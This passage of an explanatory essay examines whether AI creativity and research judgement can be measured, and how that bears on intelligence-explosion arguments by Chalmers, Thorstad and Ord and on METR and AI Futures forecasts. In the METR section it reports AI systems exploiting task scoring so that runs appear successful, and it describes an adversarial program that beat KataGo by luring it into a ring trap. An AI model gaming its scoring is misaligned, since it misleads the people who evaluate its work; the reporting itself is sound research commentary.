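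One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. According to Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi), he came up with the plan to combine two very different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" him and came up with dozens of steps that amazed him.

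### What kind of creativity is this?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't before. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped one of Euclid's assumptions and found new kinds of geometry.

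Huang and colleagues judge that language models' work is mainly combinational, with limited exploration and almost no transformation. Their review stops at June 2026, and later results make "limited" hard to defend. The Jacobian counterexample is high-level exploration, because the rules for building such functions were familiar but nobody had found this one in 87 years. The unit distance result is also exploratory, since the arrangements had always been possible but experts had believed they didn't exist. The plan for the Riemann hypothesis was combinational, but it came from Alpöge rather than Claude. Claude's later steps seem to have been mostly exploratory.

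The Unique Games proof is the strongest candidate for being transformational, if its construction is as new as Moshkovitz says. But it answers a question that people asked in 2002, in terms they already understood. A new concept that changed which questions mathematicians ask would be a clearer case, and none of these results has done that yet. It may be too early to tell, because it often takes decades to see how useful a new concept is. Most professional mathematicians never meet this standard either.

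People chose the problem in each of these cases. OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge thanked a friend for asking him about the Jacobian conjecture, according to CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek*. People had also decided beforehand that these questions were important. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of unsolved problems, relies on mathematicians' opinions to judge how significant each one is, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

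Some mathematicians think choosing questions is the more important skill. The critical blog post *Slopocalypse* calls solved problems only a proxy for new understanding. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł makes a similar complaint about the Riemann proof, which came as 17 million lines of computer code. He says the real object of mathematics is the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians used to think of new ones while struggling with the old ones, and they may stop if machines take over that work.

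These are serious worries about the future of mathematics, but they are weaker as arguments about what AI can do. Nobody has shown that AI is bad at choosing problems. Companies have mostly not asked it to choose them, because solving a famous problem is better advertising than solving a new one.

### Intuition in the game of Go

People often say that choosing a good problem takes intuition, which Kahneman and Klein see as trained recognition. For years, Go was the standard example of a game that needed intuition. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences. Strong players can see at a glance that a move looks right, and often can't explain why. Programs that relied on calculation were still poor at Go long after Deep Blue succeeded at chess.

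Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It replaced most of the calculation with two neural networks. The first gives each possible move a probability, based on what strong players did in millions of earlier positions, so the program can ignore most moves. The second estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. The program still looks ahead, but only along a few promising lines. In an earlier match, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in chess.

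AlphaGo Zero, the later version that taught itself, shows that learned judgement can play Go well alone, though calculation still adds a great deal. When David Silver and colleagues (2017) made it choose moves without looking ahead, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten a professional in 2015. When it could also look ahead, its rating was 5,185, a difference that implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version that looks ahead.

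This is intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense. It comes from experience, works at a glance, and depends on patterns nobody has written down. AlphaGo also went beyond imitating people. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that its first network gave a one-in-10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

Machine intuition can also fail badly. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on similar principles. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo didn't detect that the ring was about to be captured. Ordinary human players don't fall for this trick, and an amateur learned to beat KataGo with it. KataGo's training had included hardly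 any such positions, so it had no basis for judging who was winning. People's intuitions also fail outside their experience, but seldom on something so obvious to a beginner.

### Forecasting and research judgement

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so critics reasonably ask how well AI systems judge situations that are less clearly defined. Forecasting contests test this by having entrants estimate the probability of real events, such as an election result or a company's next move, and scoring the estimates once the outcome is known. Entrants can't rely on memorised answers because the events haven't happened yet.

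In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

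These contests cover a few months, about the range in which good human forecasters do well. They don't show that AI can foresee events years ahead, and Kahneman and Klein doubt anyone can. The bots may also succeed partly because they read more news than a person could. But they still have to weigh that evidence and decide how confident to be, which many people would call judgement.

Researchers have begun to test research judgement, the kind of judgement that matters most to the intelligence explosion. In BrainBench, by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024), test-takers see two summaries of a neuroscience study, one with altered results, and have to pick the real one. Language models averaged 81% and human experts 63%. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked which of two AI research ideas had worked better in experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up related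 papers. On language-processing ideas it was right 64% of the time, while experts did no better than chance, at 49%. Leading models without the extra training also did no better than chance.

The experts' poor result is consistent with the weak link that Si and colleagues found between reviewers' first impressions and later scores. The model improved when it had thousands of examples with known outcomes. People build intuition from the same kind of feedback, but a working scientist may see the outcomes of only a few dozen projects in a career. A machine could therefore become a better judge of small decisions like these than the people who trained it.

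Choosing between two ideas is still much easier than deciding what to spend ten years on. Models may also judge ideas by the wrong criteria. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. The need for good judges of ideas has also grown. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, and the new bottleneck is checking and evaluating them.

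AI systems are hard to train for large decisions because the feedback can take so long. In *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system. His circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred system. A machine rewarded for accurate predictions would have rejected the better theory. Patel thinks the theory survived through some mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that scientists can't yet put into words, let alone turn into a training method.

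That is a good argument that current training methods may not teach this skill, but it is less clear that people have it. Johannes Kepler, who later discovered that planets move in ellipses, first believed that the distances between the planets followed from the five regular solids, such as the cube. He found this theory beautiful, but it was wrong. We mostly remember the scientists whose hunches succeeded, so scientific intuition probably looks more reliable in history books than it is.

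### What performance can and can't show

Braga and Logan's prediction that a computer would never make a scientific breakthrough has failed, at least in mathematics. Critics can still make the separate claim that the machine's work wasn't *really* creative. Huang and colleagues distinguish claims about performance, meaning the quality of the output, from claims about the psychological process behind it. They set out three arguments against calling language models creative, all of which are compatible with the output being very good: a model has no intentions, it doesn't consciously evaluate its ideas, and it has no body or direct experience of the world.

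The three arguments aren't equally relevant to a forecast. If lacking a body made a model worse at designing physical objects, engineers could measure the difference in its designs. Evaluation has a practical side too. A model that tries twenty approaches to a proof, drops nineteen and finishes the one that works has evaluated them well enough for the purpose, whether or not it did so consciously.

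One difference in the process that matters in practice is how much data a model needs. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, roughly 100,000 times as many. Needing so much data could be a serious handicap in a new field where little exists. But a trained model can learn some new things quickly. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. People don't start from nothing either, since evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Whether AI learns inefficiently therefore depends on whether its training is more like a childhood or like evolution, and it probably has something of both.

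Performance tests can't settle whether a machine feels the joy or sense of beauty on Braga and Logan's list. Mathematicians describe a flash of pleasure when a proof comes together, but the proof would look the same without it. We infer that other people have such feelings because they are built like us and tell us about them. A language model isn't built like us, and its training text contains many descriptions of how insight feels, so it could describe the feeling convincingly even if it had never felt it.

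## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a measure of intelligence?

People may never agree on whether a machine that proves theorems is really creative, or even intelligent. That is a problem for anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, because they are predicting that intelligence will grow. To avoid this problem, Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 without referring to intelligence, using abilities that we can compare one at a time, such as programming.

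Chalmers's first version of the argument assumes that every system has an intelligence score. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design. Chalmers admits that critics may deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", or doubt that anyone can compare it between people and machines.

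### An explosion without intelligence

The second version uses two abilities, *G* and *H*. *G*, which doesn't have to be the g factor, drives the explosion. *H* is one we care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace. In one of Chalmers's examples, *G* is programming ability and *H* is a particular kind of reasoning.

*G* must be a self-amplifying capacity. This means that we must be able to build a system with more *G* than we have, and that whenever one of the systems that follow has more *G* than another, its ability to build systems with *G* must be greater by at least the same ratio.

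Suppose that we have 1 unit of programming ability and can build a machine with 1.1 units. The machine has 1.1 times our *G*, so the best machine it can build must have at least 1.1 times the *G* of the best machine we can build, or 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. That machine can build one with 1.331, and so on. At 10% a generation, *G* passes 100 in the 49th generation. Strict tracking only has to hold for as many generations as the forecast needs.

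The link between *G* and *H* can be much weaker. *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H* we choose, a high enough level of *G* guarantees it. *H* need not grow in proportion to *G*, so it may lag far behind. Suppose *H* = 1 + log₁₀*G*. When *G* has grown from 1 to 100, *H* has grown only from 1 to 3. For *H* to reach 100, *G* would have to reach 10⁹⁹, which takes 2,392 generations. If each generation lasted a month, *G* would grow a hundredfold in about four years and *H* in about 200. Chalmers's conclusion that *H* reaches any level we name would still be true, but few people would call this an explosion in *H*.

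*H* may also have a ceiling. If *H* = 3 − 2/*G*, it rises from 1 to 2.98 as *G* rises from 1 to 100, almost the same gain as before. But *H* never reaches 3, however much *G* grows, so it doesn't loosely track *G* and doesn't explode.

### Does getting better at one thing bring the rest?

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds, which he calls structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle, such as gains that shrink with each generation, would stop *G* from amplifying itself. With a correlation obstacle, *G* could explode without *H* rising with it. A manifestation obstacle, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build the next machine, would stop designers from using their ability. He thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious.

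Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators repeats an example of the structural kind from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. A superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains limit how far the process could go. The form of the argument therefore can't show whether an ability is self-amplifying, which is a question of fact.

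The best objection from critics who say that machines lack wisdom or creativity is that these qualities may not correlate with other abilities. They can accept that AI systems will become extraordinarily good at programming and still ask why their other abilities should improve too. Chalmers concedes much of this. He expects intelligence to correlate better with an ability to calculate than with wisdom, and warns that correlations found among people may not hold among machines. The evidence so far is mixed. Benchmark scores correlate very strongly across AI models, but general scores poorly predicted the quality of models' scientific ideas.

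He has two replies. First, the correlation needs to hold for only one type of system that designers can build, because they could then keep to that type. Second, a machine with more *G* doesn't need more *H* itself, as long as it is better at building machines with *H*. For example, a better designer may be no happier than a worse one but could be better at creating happy systems.

The second reply is persuasive for abilities that a designer can test. To build a good composer, the designer needs a way to tell good music from bad, and people's reactions would provide one fairly quickly. It is harder to see how a designer would test for the judgement to choose a research programme that will succeed only after thirty years. The correlation objection is therefore strongest for abilities whose results take a long time to appear.

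In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the opposite objection, that progress in *H* need not bring progress in *G*. He thinks believers in the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. He observed that neural networks had greatly improved speech recognition, but that people still had to improve the networks, because recognising speech hadn't helped the networks do so. The distinction is sound, but his example is out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, though he calls these minor examples of automation.

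### Is every measure too human?

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, treats Chalmers's paper as a mystery story that withholds its solution until the end. Chalmers found only one concrete objection to the explosion argument in Dennett's paper, that any measure of intelligence will be too human-centred. He replies that people would still care about such a measure, and that the argument might also work for a less human-centred measure that people haven't devised.

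The first answer is a good defence of *H*, which we choose because we care about it. It is a weaker defence of *G*, because *G* has to drive the process. A machine could keep improving at human IQ puzzles without getting any better at building machines. But Dennett's charge has little force against *G* if *G* is an ability with a practical test. For example, if one machine's program runs twice as fast as another's, that difference does not depend on human vanity.

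The economist Robin Hanson thought that an intelligence explosion would add little, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually take people just as far. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade would come to only 90 points in 300 years. He was probably right that this is too slow, but he treated IQ points as units that can be added up over centuries. The tests didn't show measurement invariance even between generations, so nobody knows what a gain of 90 points would mean.

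A measure can also be too far from what people mean by intelligence. Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, ranked machines by which problems they could solve in principle, using a classification from the theory of computation. He argued that a machine in one class can't create a machine in a higher class, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that a mouse, an ape and Einstein could all belong to the same class. If so, a machine much more intelligent than Einstein may belong to it too.

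### One improvement on three scales

Even an uncontroversial ability can seem to explode on one scale and not on another. Walsh defines the singularity as exponential growth in machine intelligence, then points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we plot its logarithm. Whether the growth is exponential therefore depends on the scale as well as the machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes this among the arguments that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

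Chalmers had already made a similar concession about the proportionality thesis. He says that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. In the programming example, each machine has 1.1 times the *G* of the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines improve by a fixed amount each time, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so the gains are no longer proportionate.

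Chess ratings show this with real units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

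Progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, but it has nearly stopped when measured by the chance of winning. All three columns are correct, so someone could cite the odds to announce an explosion or the chance of winning to dispute one.

Chalmers would restrict the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, and Walsh assumes an "appropriate and reasonable scale". This rules out silly scales, but intuition doesn't help much in choosing among the reasonable ones. For example, few chess players have a firm opinion on whether a grandmaster is twice or a hundred times as good as a strong amateur.

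### What survives a change of scale

Ord works out which conclusions depend on the choice of measure. He calls two measures "similar" if growth without limit in either one implies growth without limit in the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. Suppose a measure equals 1/(10 − *t*) after *t* years. It is 1 after 9 years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years. It passes every finite level before the tenth year ends. Its base-10 logarithm is 0, 1 and 2 at those times, so it rises much more slowly, but it also passes every finite level before the tenth year ends. A prediction that growth will reach infinity by a certain date therefore holds on both scales or on neither.

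Less extreme predictions don't have this protection. In one of Ord's examples, a measure grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If this pattern continues, growth is faster than any exponential. But the natural logarithm of the measure goes from about 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6, so its percentage growth is slowing. Whether progress is accelerating, and whether research has increasing or diminishing returns, can therefore depend on the scale, even when both scales are natural ones.

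When two measures aren't similar, even infinity can be harmless. Engineers often measure a machine by its average time between failures. If a system does one-hour tasks, that time depends on its reliability as follows:

| Reliability | Failures | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 task in 10 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 1 task in 100 | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 task in 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
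| 100% | None | Infinite |

The last step adds only a tenth of a percentage point to reliability, but it takes the time between failures from 1,000 hours to infinity. This is possible because the infinity just means that the system has stopped making mistakes. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the coordinates had produced it and that nothing infinite happens there.

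METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures, so an infinite horizon would show perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but not creativity. Ord adds that other systems might be much better at the tested skills than one with an infinite horizon, because they could solve harder problems with less computing power. The horizon also measures how long a system can work, not how fast, so Ord doubts that a longer horizon would much shorten the time needed to build the next system.

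Ord is similarly cautious about effective compute. Companies have recently improved AI largely by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Unlimited computation would solve many such problems. Ord thinks that performance might level off where answers can't be scored cleanly, so effective compute could reach infinity without AI becoming better than people at everything. AI's proofs in 2026 don't settle this, because computers can check answers in mathematics.

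Ord's main mathematical result is that a quantity growing in separate steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks generation times will probably hit a minimum, so he expects any explosive phase to settle into rapid exponential growth and later level off.

One kind of prediction about very fast progress needs only a ranking of systems. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast, so that each year brings the progress that people alone would have made in a decade. To check this, we would need to recognise the systems that people would have built in ten years, but we wouldn't have to say how many times better they were than today's. Relabelling the scale therefore wouldn't affect the prediction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)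 cites a forecast of this type by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, who give a more than 50% chance that AI will lead to at least a century of technological progress in a decade. The weakness of such predictions is that we can never observe what people would have achieved alone, so any comparison will rest on an estimate.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes the quantity that grows in an intelligence explosion to be general intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that this concept makes sense for machines, which critics doubt, and that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly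 strong evidence.

Steep growth often doesn't last. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. That year is almost over and the population is a little over 8 billion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a related criticism from Theodore Modis, who argued that an S-shaped curve fitted Kurzweil's data better than an exponential one, in which case complexity should have grown fastest around 1990.

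Thorstad gives several reasons why progress in AI should slow down. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Progress can also run into physical limits, such as the heat a chip gives off, and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.

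Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A 2022 review by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in each of five fields (chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling), computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential improvement, and says that nobody has.

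For chess and Go, this argument depends on the choice of scale. The performance figures are Elo ratings, and linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. This reply is weaker for weather forecasts, which people can score in ordinary units such as degrees. METR's time horizon has also grown exponentially, although that doesn't make it a measure of general intelligence.

Thorstad's better point is that any such metric would have to satisfy the proportionality thesis as well as show accelerating growth. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Anyone who says that computers became 33 million times as intelligent has to explain what that means, and why a machine with a large lead on that scale should have a proportionate lead in designing machines.

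Thorstad applies this to a model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumes that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, largely because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad replies that transistors aren't intelligence and that the effort wasn't constant, since each doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

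Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is also thin. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation, from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. This criticism seems right. Chalmers wrote that his argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

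Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad here, but it also limits what Thorstad's own examples can prove. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion. This applies to fifty years of disappointing drug research as well as to Turing.

### When progress adds researchers

The strongest reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. In his examples, better drugs and crops didn't create more scientists. AI research could be different, because a more efficient AI system lets a company run more copies on the same chips. If those copies can do research, each gain in efficiency adds to the research workforce. Ord shows how recent models include both this feedback and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The models still produce explosive growth, as long as the extra researchers more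 than offset the difficulty.

Thorstad's figure for chips shows how this could happen. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose that AI systems did all the research and that every doubling let twice as many of them work. The next doubling would need 1.14 times as much research but have twice the workforce, so it would take 57% as long. After a first doubling of 24 months, the second would take about 14 months and the third about 8.

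Real chips couldn't follow that schedule because somebody has to build the factories, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad has in mind. Software can improve without new factories, so the reply is more convincing there. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend it in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), which answers recent philosophical critics, including Thorstad. They present evidence for strong growth in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions that would produce it. They also defend a weaker form of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support.

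The evidence in *Rebooting the singularity* leaves room for doubt about whether progress would speed up. That happens only if *r*, roughly the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out errors in the figures for linear programming, a method of finding the best solution to certain practical problems, and thought the central estimate should be about 1.08. Kirk-Giannini preferred a simpler calculation that gives 1.66. The 90% range runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values at which progress would slow down.

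Kirk-Giannini and the critic also disagreed about how much research identical copies would add. Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating one talented engineer, Ava. He argued that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hires more engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it grows. The critic answered that the copies would all have Ava's blind spots, whereas science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. Kirk-Giannini is probably right about a few copies, but the critic has the better case about a million, since language models' answers to creative tasks already resemble one another much more than people's do.

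*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds a range of views in the economic literature and concludes that extremely rapid growth remains plausible. It cites a 2013 survey by Anders Sandberg, who found that very rapid growth becomes probable in existing models if some form of mental ability becomes cheap to copy. It also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who sees the crucial question as how far information can replace other inputs, such as materials and machinery. Thorstad may therefore be right that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't prove their case, but diminishing returns don't refute it.

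### What a missing ability changes

An incomplete measure most weakens the version of the argument that Thorstad attacks. That version is about growth in *general* intelligence, so a measure that omits creativity or judgement tracks the wrong quantity. Even if such a measure did rise a thousandfold, that would be no reason to expect machines that surpass people at everything.

Good's version avoids the problem by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. But it would be hard to know when such a machine exists. A machine could come first in every test anyone has devised and still be a poor designer, if design depends on something the tests don't measure.

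Chalmers's version of the argument is the least affected by omissions. *G* can leave out humour, kindness and a love of music, provided that the ability to build machines with more *G* doesn't depend on them. *H* can be as narrow as we like, but the conclusion then applies only to *H*. Someone who expects an explosion in programming ability to cure cancer has to argue separately that medical research would improve with it, and it would be much harder to argue that the explosion would bring world peace.

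Models in which AI multiplies the number of researchers don't have to measure intelligence, but they usually begin with AI that can do a human researcher's whole job. If the AI lacks even one of the abilities that job requires, the speedup may be limited. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on programming and experiments and 10 on deciding what to try. If AI reduces the 90 days to almost nothing but can't help with the decisions, the project still takes about 10 days. Research becomes about ten times as fast, then stops accelerating until AI can make the decisions too.

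Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to show how a bottleneck would limit an algorithm, and sees this as a reason for scepticism. But Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year, would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. An index of programming ability couldn't distinguish a tenfold speed-up from an explosion, because it would keep rising after research had stopped speeding up.

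## How do forecasters allow for abilities they cannot measure?

Most recent forecasters predict when AI systems will be able to do AI research, rather than when machines will become intelligent. They focus on this ability because it would drive an intelligence explosion whatever else the systems could do. The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a superhuman AI researcher as one so capable that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any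 AI.

Such a definition allows for every ability without anyone having to list them in advance. If good research takes intuition or common sense, no company will replace its scientists with a system that lacks these abilities. But the definition only helps us recognise the milestone when it arrives. To predict the date, forecasters still need something they can measure now.

### How METR measures a time horizon

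METR's time horizon has been the most popular choice. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world, and an hour of human work is easier to interpret than a percentage.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI system then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve of the system's success rate against task length, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero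 for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 12 hours, and an 80% chance for one that takes about 1.5 hours. A curve through those two points gives a 72% chance of success on a three-hour task and 39% on a 24-hour one. It reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR's range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 61 hours, and it thought companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more.

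When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one would take about 14 months at the new rate and 18 at the old one. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm either estimate.

The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite test of success, unlike most jobs, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs illegitimate, mostly because the system had exploited the scoring.

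Long tasks require planning, memory and the ability to notice mistakes, so the time horizon captures some abilities that short test questions miss. It can't capture research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, because METR has already chosen the problem.

The AI Futures Project used to forecast when the automated coder would arrive by estimating the time horizon it would need. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the horizon should grow faster as effective compute rises, and this choice can change the forecast date enormously.

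Forecasters now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus one to double, then extend the trend. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2 in six months, it should reach 3 after another six months, then 5, then 9. They also use AI companies' revenue. Unlike a test, both measures respond to any ability that matters to engineers or customers, including abilities nobody has thought of testing. But engineers are poor judges of their own uplift, and revenue also depends on prices and marketing.

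### A number for research taste

An automated coder would not necessarily be a good researcher. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can implement experiments 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer but needn't be good at thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore gives research taste its own number, which represents how much a researcher learns from a given amount of experimenting. Two teams with the same chips and equally fast programmers can make very different progress if one keeps choosing the wrong experiments.

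The scale for this number comes from differences between people. The model assumes that a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. It extends this pattern beyond the human range, multiplying the value by 3.7 for every further three standard deviations. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments well enough to get about 51 times (3.7³) the median value from each.

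Very high IQs present the same difficulty. Nobody is nine standard deviations above the median, so no data can show whether such a researcher would be 51 times as good as the median one, or five times. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If top researchers were only twice as good as median ones, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would be 8 times as good. The figure is uncertain even within the human range, because a few leading researchers set the direction for everyone else, which makes it hard to separate their taste from their influence.

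The model also assumes that taste improves by a steady number of standard deviations as AI systems become more capable in general. If AI now has the taste of a median researcher and gains three standard deviations a year, it will match the best researchers in one year. It will take four months longer if AI is actually one standard deviation below the median now, or a year longer if it starts at the median but gains at half the rate.

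The group's own results are similarly sensitive. In November 2026, a simple extrapolation of research taste gave a median date of July 2027 for the superhuman researcher, or September 2027 if the forecasters allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. The full model gave February 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the full model's date was earlier partly because automation also speeds up progress in that model, and partly because AI in the model usually had more taste already, typically that of a median researcher by September 2026.

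No test established that level. The closest is probably Jiaxin Wen's test of picking the better of two research ideas, but nobody knows how to convert its scores into standard deviations of research taste. The model therefore allows for taste without measuring it. This is better than leaving taste out, because readers can see the assumption and change it, but a precise forecast date can make them think somebody has measured the ability.

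### Making the same researcher cheaper

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) avoid the problem by starting from AI that can already do research as well as people can, then asking how quickly it could improve its own software. In later models, Davidson and colleagues treat this improvement as a gain in efficiency, which lets the same chips run more copies of an equally able AI.

Ord derives the mathematics from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. If *A* is efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour, the rate at which efficiency improves is

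d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

The constant *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* shows how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. With human researchers, *L* doesn't rise automatically when software improves. With AI researchers, labour equals the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, so the equation becomes

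d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

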